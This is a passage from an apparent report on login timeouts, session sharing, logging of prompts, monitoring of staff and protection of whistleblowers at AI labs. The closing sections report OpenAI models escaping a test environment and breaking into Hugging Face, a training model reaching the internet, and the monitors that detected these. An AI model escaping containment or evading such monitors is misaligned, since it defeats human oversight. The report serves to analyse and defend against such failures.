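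Only four of 42 logins to a local computer ran into a problem, and the average frustration rating was 1.69 on a scale from 1 to 5. In the interviews, though, 10 participants complained about timed locks, which can disrupt work in ways that login times don't measure. Some said the screen often locked while they were sitting in front of it without typing, which broke their train of thought. One described keeping a timer in their head to remember to touch the keyboard every ten minutes or so.

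The participants were volunteers, so people who found logins annoying may have been more likely to take part. *The Great Authentication Fatigue* (Sasse, Steves and colleagues, 2014) appears to describe the same 23 diaries, so the two papers count as one study.

*DuoLungo* (Prapty and Tsudik, 2026) measured one login step on a much larger scale. It analysed nine months of logs from a computing school's Linux cluster at the University of California, Irvine, where users type a password and then usually approve the login on their phones. Almost all of the roughly 2,560 users were students, and more than half were majoring in computer science. Approving a login took 9.29 seconds on average, or 7.82 seconds without the slowest 5 percent of cases. The higher figure is better for adding up lost time. The user didn't complete the phone step in 4.35 percent of logins, so those logins failed. The 57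 students who answered a survey generally found the system easy but annoying.

### Ways around the lock

Some of the NIST participants jiggled the mouse to stop the screen from locking, or carried their laptops with them. Others printed documents or took notes on paper to avoid logging in repeatedly during a long task. One participant knew of a five-dollar USB device that imitates mouse movements but preferred not to "beat the system".

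Hospital staff, who move between shared computers all day, have gone further. *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, by Koppel, Smith and colleagues, draws on interviews with and observations of hundreds of medical workers. At one hospital, sensors ended a session when they detected no one nearby, so clinicians put Styrofoam cups over them. At another, the most junior member of a medical team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboards. Clinicians elsewhere offered their open session to the next person as a "professional courtesy", even during security training.

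One physician's dictation system timed out after five minutes, and logging back in took a minute. He estimated that he spent almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day logging in, which would mean about 90 logins, or one every nine minutes. His estimate is probably close to the worst case. Koppel and colleagues collected examples without counting them, so their work shows what people do but not how often.

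People may also stop using a system that keeps logging them out. Emergency clinicians interviewed for *Influences on Emergency Clinician Use of Health Information Exchange* gave frequent logouts as one reason to avoid a system for looking up patient records. Similarly, a researcher who has to log in to an AI lab's gateway every few minutes may turn to a personal account with a public chatbot, and the lab would have no record of that use.

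Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) offer an explanation for this behaviour in *The Compliance Budget*. They interviewed 17 employees of two large companies and found that whether people followed security rules depended largely on how the rules burdened or benefited them personally. In their theory, people tolerate a limited amount of extra effort for security and stop complying once they reach that limit. *Comply or die is dead*, which analyses interviews with 126 employees, also identifies conflict with productive work as a reason for breaking rules.

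Neither set of interviews can show how large this budget is. But a strict timeout adds seconds of logging in and, if the theory is right, also uses up some of people's willingness to follow other rules, such as keeping personal keys out of shared scripts.

### How a strict timeout can put the wrong name in the log

A short timeout leaves strangers less time to find an open session. But if logging in is slow, a short timeout also gives colleagues a reason to keep one session going and share it.

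Suppose eight researchers take turns testing a helpful-only model on one offline computer. Logging in takes a minute, and a session ends after two minutes without input. Lee logs in at nine. When Lee finishes, a colleague takes over before the session ends, and later someone else takes over from the colleague, still in Lee's session. By noon, the log lists three people's prompts under Lee's name.

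Suppose, as an invented example, that people do 5 percent of their work on this computer in somebody else's session, so the name in the log is right 95 percent of the time. If a stricter timeout leads to more sharing and raises that share to 30 percent, the accuracy falls to 70 percent. The timeout improves attribution only if it prevents more wrong names from strangers using open sessions than it causes through sharing. That seems unlikely in a room that strangers rarely enter and where colleagues change places many times a day.

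Faking activity can also deprive a laptop's owner of a good defense. A record of when the laptop locked can help clear its owner, as it did when Lee went to lunch. If Lee uses a mouse jiggler, the laptop never locks, so any colleague could use it during lunch. Its records would look as if somebody had used it the whole time, and an investigator might reasonably conclude that Lee was at the desk.

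Limiting each person to one session can cause the sharing it might seem to prevent. A nurse told Koppel and colleagues about a hospital system that refused a login if the user was already logged in elsewhere. If a nurse about to go into surgery had left a session open on another computer, she had to take off her sterile gown or shout for a colleague to log her out, and that colleague would be working in her session.

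### Logging in with a badge

Some hospitals have tried to remove the reason for sharing by making logins faster. *Evaluation of a proximity card authentication system for health care settings* (Fontaine, Zheng and colleagues, 2016) studied badge readers on about 120 computers in a birthing centre and an obstetrics clinic at the University of Michigan. Staff typed a password for their first login of the day on each computer. For the next four hours, they could log in to that computer by holding their badge within about 5 centimetres of the reader. Tapping the badge again locked the computer.

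Fontaine and colleagues surveyed the staff five months before the readers arrived and three months after.

| Answer | Before (71 people) | After (33 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Had used a computer under another person's login | 33.8% | 6.1% |
| Said others had used a computer under their login | 31.0% | 6.1% |
| Found logging in somewhat or very fast | 38.0% | 75.8% |
| Felt somewhat or very pleased about repeated logins | 7.0% | 63.6% |

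This is the most direct evidence that fast logins make the names in a log more accurate, but it probably exaggerates the effect. The first survey asked whether people had ever used another person's login, while the second asked only about the three months since the installation, so reported sharing would have fallen somewhat even if nobody had changed their behaviour. The second survey was also small. Only two people in it admitted using someone else's login, which is consistent with a true rate of about 1 to 20 percent. There was also no comparison group without readers. Sharing probably fell, but it is hard to tell by how much.

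*Clinical impact and value of workstation single sign-on* (Gellert, Crouch and colleagues, 2017) measured login times at six US hospitals that had introduced badge readers. Typing a login had taken 29.3 seconds on average. Reconnecting with a badge took 16.4 seconds, or 11.9 if the user had been active in the previous 20 minutes, but the first login of a shift became slower, at 34.6 seconds. Over a week with 65,202 logins, the badges saved 2,256 users a net 168 hours, or about four and a half minutes each.

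The times for typed logins are believable. In *The Effectiveness of Near-Field Communication Integrated with a Mobile Electronic Medical Record*, a simulation with 25 physicians, logging in on a PC took 30 to 36 seconds. Becker's Hospital Review's *How single sign-on within EHRs can save clinicians time* reports a later study of the badge system, covering 12,903 users at 19 hospitals, in which reconnecting took 8.9 seconds.

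*Clinician Time Savings and Financial Value of Workstation Single Sign-On* (Gellert, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger savings at 55 hospitals in the UK and Ireland, worth £54.1 million a year. The estimate assumes that clinicians had previously logged in properly every time, although the observers found that workarounds were common. People who shared a session had never spent that time logging in, so a badge reader couldn't save it. The paper calculates that the value would have been only £10.2 million if login times had been the same as in the US. It also reports an average saving of 316 hours per clinician, but its totals work out at about 76 hours. Three of the authors work for Imprivata, the company that sells the system, and Gellert advises it.

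In a workplace where people already share sessions a lot, the faster logins from badge readers will save less time than the vendor predicts but correct more names in the log.

### The case for short locks

Short locks are little trouble if people can unlock their computers with a touch. Locking is easy, and Dartmouth's *Lock Before You Walk*, a guide for computer users, calls it "frictionless" because every major operating system has a keyboard shortcut for it. Most of the effort comes when the user returns. A fingerprint reader or badge makes unlocking quick when it works, but *A Study of Authentication in Daily Life* found that many types of authentication wrongly rejected people 3 to 12 percent of the time. One participant in a NIST study had to put moisturiser on a finger before the reader would recognise it. When the reader still didn't work, the participant couldn't remember the password,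 having hardly ever typed it.

Locks also protect people from false blame. Weber State University holds its users "responsible for any activity originating from their accounts" that they can reasonably be expected to control. Under a rule like this, Lee could be held responsible for what a colleague did on Lee's unlocked laptop, because Lee could have locked it. Locking it also protects Lee's other colleagues, because fewer of them come under suspicion.

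Locking a screen partly benefits colleagues, so people who consider only themselves will do it less often than is best for the team. That is a good argument for a rule, but it has to be one that people will follow. Indiana State University's *Standard for Device Screen Lock* suggests that computers in busy areas or with highly sensitive data may need to lock well before the usual 15 minutes, which makes sense. It also refuses exemptions for "perceived inconvenience", which may lead people to work around the lock, as the clinicians did with their cups.

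### Comparing the costs

Suppose, for illustration, that a lab has 2,000 researchers who each unlock a computer ten times a day, 230 days a year, and that each unlock takes 8 seconds.

2,000 × 10 × 230 × 8 seconds = 36.8 million seconds, or about 10,200 hours a year

That is the working time of between five and six people. For each researcher, it comes to 80 seconds a day, or about five hours a year.

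Measured values give a similar total. The NIST participants recorded 167 work logins to a local computer or NIST's own network, an average of 7.3 per person, and not all of these were unlocks. If each person unlocked 7.3 times a day and each unlock took 9.29 seconds, the time students took to approve a login by phone, the lab would lose a little under 8,700 hours. Typing a password as well would add to this.

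If unlocking takes 1 second, the total time falls to about 1,300 hours, or 38 minutes per researcher per year. If the quick method fails 3 to 12 percent of the time and the user then spends 14 seconds typing a password, the total is between 1,800 and 3,400 hours. The 14-second figure comes from Steves and colleagues, who used a keystroke model to estimate that a skilled user needs about that long to log in to a web email account by hand.

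Locking pays for itself in prevented losses if

incidents per year without locks × loss per incident × share prevented > yearly cost of locking

At $150 an hour, the 8-second unlock costs about $1.5 million a year and the 1-second unlock about $190,000. The table assumes locking prevents half of the incidents, since a 15-minute timeout still left about half of Lee's time away from the desk exposed. For ordinary work, it assumes a loss of $100,000 per incident, because Conti and colleagues cite a higher average for incidents caused by insiders of all kinds. The loss of $50 million per incident for restricted models is a guess.

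| What the intruder could reach | Loss per incident | Break-even rate, 8-second unlock | Break-even rate, 1-second unlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | $100,000 | 31 incidents a year | 4 incidents a year |
| Weights or a helpful-only model | $50 million | 1 incident in 16 years | 1 incident in 130 years |

The result depends mainly on how often people misuse a colleague's open computer, which is the number a lab is least likely to know. A lab can measure how long its logins take and list what each laptop can reach. But without locks, it might have several serious incidents a year or one in a century, and the published evidence is too limited to rule out either.

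Even so, 31 serious incidents a year at one lab seems implausible. Conti and colleagues cite a survey in which 53 percent of 557 large organisations had experienced a security incident caused by an insider, a figure that covers every kind of insider misuse. An 8-second unlock therefore probably costs more than it saves for ordinary work. A 1-second unlock may not pay for itself in prevented losses either, but ten seconds a day is little time to spend on protecting people from false blame, a benefit the table leaves out.

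The table also leaves out interruptions. Suppose one lock in ten happens while somebody is still at their desk, and they need a minute to refocus. The lab would lose another 7,700 hours a year, six times as much as it loses to the 1-second unlocks. Faster unlocking wouldn't reduce this lost time, because the screen has already gone dark. A nurse quoted in *Medical and nursing clinician perspectives* complained that a program shut down while she was at her desk using it, and that the IT department refused to extend the time limit. Getting people to lock their screens by hand when they leave, with a longer timeout as a backup, would reduce these interruptions.

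A lab can also apply strict locks to fewer people. If only 100 of the 2,000 researchers can reach weights or helpful-only models, strict locks for them alone would cost about $77,000 a year, even at 8 seconds per unlock. One $50 million incident every 330 years or so would justify that cost.

### Where locking pays

Strict locking makes most sense in rooms that many people share or pass through. Somebody who works alone behind a locked door gains little from a five-minute timeout. Conti and colleagues list customers, janitors and delivery staff as people who might use an unattended computer, but point out that a co-worker in the same room can get to it sooner. A timeout works better against visitors than against the person at the next desk, so people in shared rooms also need to lock their computers by hand.

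The case is also strong wherever weights or helpful-only models are within reach. The lab can protect them without locking the whole laptop. Its gateway can require a touch on a hardware key to open a session with a helpful-only model, then end the session after a few idle minutes. The researcher's papers and code stay on the screen, so they can read for ten minutes without interruption, but a colleague who sits down at the laptop after the session ends can't use the restricted model.

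Both cases depend on fast unlocking, so a lab should install it before shortening any timeouts. It should also check that the new method covers every program people use. At the Michigan clinics, the main obstetrics program still required a typed password, and some staff noticed less benefit as a result. Small inconveniences matter too. One NIST participant stopped logging in with a smartcard, even though it would have been easier, because they often left the card in the computer and then couldn't get back into the building.

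After shortening the timeout, the lab can check whether people have started sharing sessions. If six people used to log in to a shared test computer each day and only two do now, the other four are probably using those two people's sessions.

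## Whether being identifiable changes behaviour, and what monitoring costs staff

Labs hope that people who know their names are on their requests will misuse models less. The best evidence comes from a hospital where staff misused patient records under their own names. Far fewer of them did it again if the hospital emailed them to say it had noticed.

### A warning by email

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a trial at a large academic medical centre. Between 1 January and 31 July 2018, the centre's monitoring system flagged 444 medical staff who had opened the record of a patient they were not treating, without permission. The night they were flagged, 219 of them received an email saying that the centre had identified them as opening a record without a known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised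 access violates privacy. The other 225 received no email.

| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again by 31 July | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further incidents | 4 | 326 |
| Further incidents involving the same patient | 4 | 313 |

The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the design leaves some doubt about its cause. The paper calls the trial nonrandomised, but its text says that the centre randomly selected the people to warn. If it chose them some other way, the two groups may have differed from the start. The centre disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so the unwarned group could carry on for months without consequences. An email might make less difference at a hospital that normally disciplines staff sooner. Anyone flagged in July had at most a month to repeat the offence. One of the paper's authors works for Protenus,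 a company that sells software for monitoring access to patient records.

Almost all the repeat incidents involved a patient whose record the employee had already opened. The centre forbids staff to look up relatives, friends or co-workers without written authorisation, and someone following a parent's test results may not have known that or taken it seriously. For such people, the email may have worked more as a lesson about the rule than as a threat. Only 13 repeats involved a new patient, and all were by employees in the unwarned group. The chance that the people responsible would all be in that group by luck is about 1 in 7,000 if there were 13 of them but about 1 in 4 if there were two, and the paper doesn't report how many there were.

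The trial also couldn't count misuse that moved to colleagues' accounts. A warned employee might have asked a colleague to look, or used a colleague's open session, as hospital staff often do.

The centre could name all 444 people from its log, but this had not prevented their first offence, and 40 percent of the unwarned group offended again. The trial had no group with anonymous access, so it can't show how much named logging deters people by itself. It does suggest that a lab gets much of the benefit of logging only if somebody reads the log and contacts people quickly.

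A lab could easily copy the method. If Lee asks a helpful-only model about something unrelated to Lee's project, the lab could email Lee that evening to ask whether the request was for work. The email should not sound like an accusation, because most of the people a lab flags will be innocent. Testing whether the emails work would be harder. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the repeat-offence rate from 10 to 5 percent, a lab would need about 430 flagged people who get the email and another 430 who don't.

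### Showing people that the system knows them

Vance, Lowry and Eggett ran two experiments on whether a reminder can prevent rule-breaking. *Using Accountability to Reduce Access Policy Violations in Information Systems* (2013) used written scenarios. Two years later, *Increasing Accountability Through User-Interface Design Artifacts* tested pictures of login screens.

The participants in the later experiment were 318 employees of a large private university who used its student records system. Each read a story in which an employee looks up a record against the rules. They then saw four versions of the login screen, drawn from 16 combinations of four features. For each version, they rated how accountable it would make them feel and how likely they would be to do what the employee did.

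| Shown on the login screen | Rise in felt accountability (scale with an 18-point range) | Implied fall in intention to break the rule (scale of 0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| A log of the user's activity | 1.21 | 0.23 |
| Signs that somebody audits the activity | 1.12 | 0.21 |
| The user's own name, photo and job | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Colleagues who are online | 0.32 | 0.06 |

The last column shows each rise in accountability multiplied by 0.187, the fall in stated intention for every extra point of accountability. By raising accountability, all four features together would lower the intention by about 0.6 points out of 10. Vance and colleagues describe the effect of accountability as very large, but they base this on multiplying 0.187 by the whole range of possible changes in accountability. The screens raised accountability by only a small part of that range.

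These results also reflect stated intentions, not behaviour. The researchers checked for a tendency to give respectable answers and concluded that it had not biased the results. But participants saw labelled screens one after another and could probably guess what the experiment was about. Only 27 percent of the people invited took part, and they may have been more conscientious than the rest. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* also measures only what staff say they would do. In its survey at a Taiwanese medical centre, which had 303 responses, staff who thought punishment was more certain or more severe said they were more willing to follow the privacy policy.

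Still, in the screen experiment, signs that somebody keeps and checks a log had more effect than the user's own name and face, which fits the hospital trial. A lab's gateway could show researchers their last ten requests to a restricted model and the date of the most recent review. This would cost almost nothing and would also help people notice when somebody else had used their key.

### Who is likely to be deterred

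A simple model of deterrence is that a person holds back if

gain from misuse < chance of being caught × loss if caught

Suppose a curious researcher would value a look at a colleague's secret project at $200, and losing the job would cost them $200,000. A chance of being caught above 1 in 1,000 is then enough to deter them. If a rival offers $2 million for the same files, even certain dismissal wouldn't deter them, and only prison or a ruinous lawsuit might. Someone who has already decided to resign loses little by being dismissed. People don't calculate this explicitly, but the example shows why the hospital result may apply to snooping out of curiosity and much less to espionage.

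The effect probably extends to carelessness, but for a different reason. A researcher who uses the helpful-only model for convenience, when the ordinary one would do, isn't deciding whether to commit a crime and may stop after a polite reminder.

The known cases of copying at AI companies give little reason to expect that being identifiable changes the behaviour of determined insiders. Linwei Ding, who copied Google's files under his own login, and Xuechen Li, who allegedly copied xAI's just before resigning, apparently put their effort into disguising the files or deleting the traces. A spy may also respond to named logging by using somebody else's name, which would make the log less accurate.

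Any deterrent effect may fade. Scientific American quotes the psychologist Cornelius König as saying that monitored staff "become habituated", and he points to growing evidence that police body cameras don't significantly change behaviour in the long term. The article also describes a 2020 study in which truck drivers with electronic monitoring were less likely to exceed the daily limit on driving hours but more likely to crash. People adapt to whatever their employer measures, and lab staff might learn to avoid the words that trigger a review.

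### Effects on stress, output and rule-breaking

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies, give the best general picture of how electronic monitoring affects staff. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020) combined 73 samples with 17,512 people in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, an early version of work they later extended. The two meta-analyses probably share many of the same studies. The figures below are correlations with monitoring, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

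| Outcome | Siegel and colleagues | Ravid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Performance | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 0.09 | – |
| Feeling that privacy has been invaded | – | 0.34 |

Neither overall figure for performance is distinguishable from zero, although Ravid and colleagues found a small gain on narrowly defined tasks. After extending the analysis to more than 23,000 people, Ravid told Scientific American that there was very little evidence that monitoring alone raises productivity. HRD's *Is employee monitoring effective?* reports a similar conclusion from Melissa Wheeler of RMIT University, who looked at a review of 57 studies on performance and trust. She found no consensus that digital surveillance improves performance. In some studies performance fell, perhaps because people were retaliating.

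There is less evidence about trust itself. The closest measures in Ravid and colleagues' work are fairness and commitment to the employer. Both were slightly lower under monitoring, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

The positive correlation between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour, which includes loafing and breaking workplace rules, seems to count against the hope that monitoring deters misuse, but it is small, at 0.09. If an employer monitored half its staff, a correlation of that size would mean that about 54 or 55 of every 100 monitored people broke rules more than the typical employee, compared with 45 or 46 of every 100 others. The result comes from 11 samples, only one of them from a laboratory study, and employers may introduce monitoring because staff are already breaking rules.

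Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, argue that monitoring itself causes rule-breaking. According to a summary by the Advisory Board (2022), they think it can weaken people's sense of responsibility for their actions, and they advise employers to treat staff fairly and not to use monitoring as punishment. This seems to contradict the login-screen experiment, in which signs of monitoring made people feel more accountable. Both could be right if the effect depends on how managers behave. Vance and colleagues themselves cite research in which accountability did harm under abusive supervisors.

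Most of this research concerns monitoring of how well people work, often in call centres, rather than security logging. Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring was linked to lower job satisfaction and higher stress mainly where the system gave staff feedback on their work. With feedback, monitoring had a correlation of −0.31 with job satisfaction and 0.27 with stress. Without it, the correlations were −0.10 and −0.02, neither clearly different from zero. A lab that opens its log only for security reviews should therefore expect less harm than one that also uses it to count each researcher's output. For this reason alone, it would be sensible to keep the log out of performance reviews.

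### What a log of prompts exposes

In another respect, a security log at an AI lab may be worse than anything in those studies. A call centre's software records how long each call took, but a full record of a researcher's prompts contains much of what the researcher was thinking, including ideas that turned out to be wrong and complaints about a manager. It might also contain a medical letter pasted in for a summary, a draft email to a journalist, or a question about how to report a safety problem to a regulator.

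Researchers who expect someone to read their logs will probably move some of their work to personal accounts. It would be worse if they stopped writing down their worries about a test, because labs rely on staff to notice when something is wrong, and those who work with the most closely monitored models are best placed to do so.

Even a log that records no text can expose a whistleblower. Suppose an anonymous complaint at a lab with 2,000 staff quotes an internal test report, and the storage log shows that only 12 people opened the report. Those 12 become the likely authors. If one of them also visited the page that explains how to make a complaint, a manager trying to identify the author will think it was that person.

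A log can also give an employer a pretext for punishing someone. A researcher who sends 50 prompts a day for 230 days sends 11,500 a year. If 1 in 1,000 breaks some minor rule, a search of the year's log will turn up 11 or 12 violations. A manager who wanted to dismiss that researcher for speaking up could cite those violations instead. Colleagues who had kept quiet would have about as many, but nobody would have searched their logs.

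### Alabama's request for names

People outside a lab can also demand these records. In August 2026, the Alabama Attorney General's Office opened an investigation into whether OpenAI had violated the state's consumer-protection laws, after the company's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The office sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information, with 16 requests.

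In request 8 of *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), the Alabama Attorney General's Office asks OpenAI to identify every employee, officer and agent who "has raised any concern or complaint" about the safety or security of any model testing. In request 9, it asks for the related documents. The subpoena defines identifying a person as giving enough information to find their current contact details, such as a home or business address, a telephone number and an email address. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that request 8 has no date limit and isn't confined to the Hugging Face test.

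The state may well want these people as witnesses, since staff who warned about testing could show what the company knew. Three weeks before the announcement, Alabama and 14 other states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, demanding that no OpenAI staff suffer for protected whistleblowing (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The Next Web reads the two documents as complementary.

But an employee who raised a concern in confidence with one manager may not have agreed to become a witness. To answer request 8, OpenAI would have to search its records and compile a list of everyone who has complained. It may never have had such a list before, and its own managers could then read it. The subpoena also requires complete, unredacted documents, except for legally privileged material, so a lab can't assume it will be able to black out names before handing records over.

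OpenAI had until 14 September to respond. Two days after the deadline, Katherine Robertson, who signed the subpoena and was then running for attorney general, said that the state had not received everything it sought (Knowles 2026, *Katherine Robertson*). She did not say whether the names were among the missing items. OpenAI could contest the scope, and The Next Web notes that none of the requests mentions consumers in Alabama. A lab deciding what to log should assume that a government or an opponent in a lawsuit may one day ask for the logs.

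### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws mostly restrict what an employer may do to a whistleblower it can identify, but they don't stop it from keeping the records that reveal who that person is.

In California, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees who report a suspected violation of the law to a government agency, or to someone at the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, also protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. It covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Neither provision protects an employee who goes to a journalist instead.

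SB 53 also requires large developers to offer these employees an anonymous way to report internally. If the reporting form sits behind single sign-on, or staff have to open it on a laptop that logs every page, the lab can work out who used it. A lab can avoid this by having an outside organisation run the form and by telling staff to use their own phones.

The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 covers more people, including contractors, suppliers' staff and former employees. It applies to violations of EU law in listed areas such as product safety and data protection, and the AI Act extends it to violations of that act. It generally protects someone who goes to the press only if official channels have failed to act, or if the person has good reason to fear retaliation or imminent danger to the public. An employer that punishes a whistleblower has to prove it had another reason.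 Whoever receives a report must keep the person's identity confidential, except in official investigations and court cases, so a demand like Alabama's could still force them to disclose the name.

Privacy law restricts access logs. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an employer needs a legal basis for collecting data about its staff. It must tell them what it collects and why, keep no more than it needs, and avoid reusing the data for purposes incompatible with the original one. Consent is rarely a sufficient basis, because employees can't easily refuse. The European Court of Human Rights, whose rulings bind every EU member state, applied similar principles in 2017 in *Bărbulescu v. Romania*. A company had dismissed an engineer after reading his private messages on a work account. The court found that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, partly because Romanian courts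 had not checked whether the company had told him beforehand how far the monitoring would go.

California's Consumer Privacy Act has covered employees of larger companies since 2023. Employers must tell them what data they collect and how long they keep it, and employees can ask for a copy, subject to exceptions. Neither California nor the EU forbids a lab from logging every prompt sent to a dangerous model, but a European lab would find it much harder to justify keeping the full text of everything its staff type into any chatbot.

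### Controlling who reads the log

A lab can keep full records and still make them difficult to browse, for example by storing names separately from content. The gateway logs a code such as U-4471 in place of the user's name, and a different team keeps the table that links codes to people. A security analyst can then judge a suspicious prompt before learning who wrote it.

The code hides Lee's identity less well than it seems to. If the record also shows a project with six members, the analyst has only six candidates. An analyst who recognises one of Lee's prompts can also use the code to find all the others. Giving Lee a new code every day would prevent that, but the monitoring system could no longer compare Lee's behaviour this week with last month's. Because the lab holds both the log and the table, a court can also order it to combine them.

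A lab can also require staff to state a reason before opening a record, and to get a second person's approval before learning the user's name. These invented lines show how an analyst called Khan might investigate one prompt.

```
2026-11-18 10:12  reader=akhan  record=81f6  opened=text
  reason=case-204
2026-11-18 10:40  reader=akhan  record=81f6  opened=name
  reason=case-204  approved_by=rsilva
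```

The approver should be outside both the security team and Lee's line of management, or the rule will do little to protect someone who has complained about either. Anthropic's Access Transparency service already records a reason code when its staff view customers' prompts, so the method is practical at a large AI company.

Nobody appears to have tested whether separate names, stated reasons or second approvals reduce snooping in logs. Vance and colleagues suggest that future research examine giving a reason. They also mention that the US National Security Agency adopted a two-person rule after Edward Snowden's leak in 2013, but they describe such restrictions as a burden on people's work and give no measure of the benefit.

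There is better evidence for logging who reads the log, because the hospital trial tested something very similar. Many staff can open a patient's record or a researcher's prompts, but few have a good reason to, and the system records who does. An analyst who looks up an ex-partner's prompts is much like a nurse who looks up an ex-partner's test results. The trial suggests that logging readers would curb this if someone outside the security team checks the log and promptly questions the reader. It gives no reason to expect much effect if nobody checks.

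There is also some evidence for telling staff what the lab keeps, but it concerns only their attitudes. Ravid and colleagues found that people felt better about monitoring when employers were more open about it and intruded less, but stress rose however the monitoring was designed. A useful notice would list what the gateway records for each model, who can read the records, how long the lab keeps them, and what would lead the lab to open them. It should also state that a court or regulator may obtain them, because researchers need to know this before deciding where to write down a concern.

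## What labs disclose and what the law requires

A lab can tell its staff exactly what it records about them, but outsiders learn much less, mostly from documents in which each company has chosen what to promise. The laws that apply to frontier developers require more such documents but set few minimum standards for access or logging.

### Anthropic's plan for central records

Anthropic has been unusually direct about the limits of its security. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard does not cover threats from sophisticated insiders, a group that includes anyone who could request access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic explained in its February 2026 risk report, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

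Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of the company's goals for improvement, with target dates. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to move toward an internal "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps complete, central records of all its critical AI development work and uses AI to search them for security threats and "concerning behavior by insiders (both human and AI)" (Anthropic, 2026).

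The goal was still open in the roadmap's 19 October 2026 version, about ten weeks before the target date. It did not appear in the change log, which lists goals that Anthropic has completed, postponed or retired. Outsiders couldn't tell how much of the record existed.

It is also unclear whether the records will cover ordinary prompts. Their stated purposes are to prevent theft, sabotage and manipulated training, and a researcher who asks a helpful-only model for malware is doing none of these. The roadmap lists dangerous use "within Anthropic itself" among the things its safeguards should prevent, but its only remaining safeguards goal with a date, automated investigation of attacks, will start with a subset of the company's products.

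Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists three experimental security projects that the company was considering in February 2026 and that bear directly on attribution: a pilot of continuous vetting for people in high-risk roles, a pilot in which staff would reach models only through programming interfaces and never handle raw weights, and software that learns each user's normal behaviour and flags departures from it. By April the company had picked two other projects. It redacts parts of its roadmap, so it may be pursuing the first three as well.

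One project Anthropic did pick was a way to check that a model's output came from a particular set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began signing all text sent to and from its models internally. By October, this had exposed one harmless fault. Signing makes the record of which model produced an output more trustworthy, but it doesn't help identify the person who sent the prompt.

The archive also describes a study of how long Anthropic should keep customers' data. Anthropic finished the study in March and decided in May not to set a new goal with a deadline, though it said it was working on better retention for certain future models. Many customers have "zero data retention" agreements. If a scientific laboratory has one, its own gateway may hold the only record of what its researchers asked.

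### OpenAI's monitoring and its staff's warnings

OpenAI's disclosures are mainly about monitoring models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* adds that the system covers all internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The system consists of probes that look for patterns in a model's internal activity, reviewers that assess conversations and tool use, and investigative agents that read transcripts and system records.

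OpenAI tested the system on a simulation of the July escape, in which its models broke into Hugging Face. The first alert came about 30 minutes after the models left their test environment, more than 30 hours before the actual break-in. In September, when a model in training found a way onto the internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later.

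These times suggest that OpenAI keeps detailed records and reads them quickly, but they are weak evidence of how well it would detect misuse by insiders. The simulation repeated an incident that OpenAI had already studied, and in both cases a model was breaking out of a restricted network, which leaves obvious traces. An employee who asks a model for a page of dangerous text leaves only the text as evidence. If the chat involves no tools, it also falls outside the category that OpenAI says it monitors completely.

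OpenAI employees can give internally deployed models access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI monitors these deployments for bypassed restrictions and for data sent to unauthorised destinations. This monitoring might well catch an agent that uploads confidential files, but an investigator would still need the employee's instructions to tell whether the agent or the employee was to blame.

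OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some staff use a model built for long tasks before it had added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. The company paused access after seeing failures that its tests had missed, and added this monitoring before letting staff use the model again.

DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times story, reports that two employees emailed executives months before the July escape to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as fast as possible. An OpenAI spokesman told the newspaper that the company takes such concerns seriously but recognises "a need to move faster" on security.

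In a November 2026 story that NDTV republished, Reuters cited five people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. The broad access to project details described earlier came from keeping most of OpenAI's code in a single repository. The repository's size may once have deterred intruders, but an AI agent can now search it. Three people also said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, which employees often modified.

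Broad access makes a leak more likely and harder to trace. In the earlier example of a key with eight holders, Lee's laptop address and badge record together multiplied the odds that Lee was responsible by 150, to a probability of 96 percent. If 2,000 people could have opened the leaked file, the same evidence would give odds of 150 to 1,999, a probability of about 7 percent. With 40 people, the probability would be 79 percent.

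OpenAI disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, that the main repository contains no model weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of Reuters' sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Another said that in August a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security. The critics and the company may both be right if they are describing different years, but neither gave figures for how many people have access to which material.

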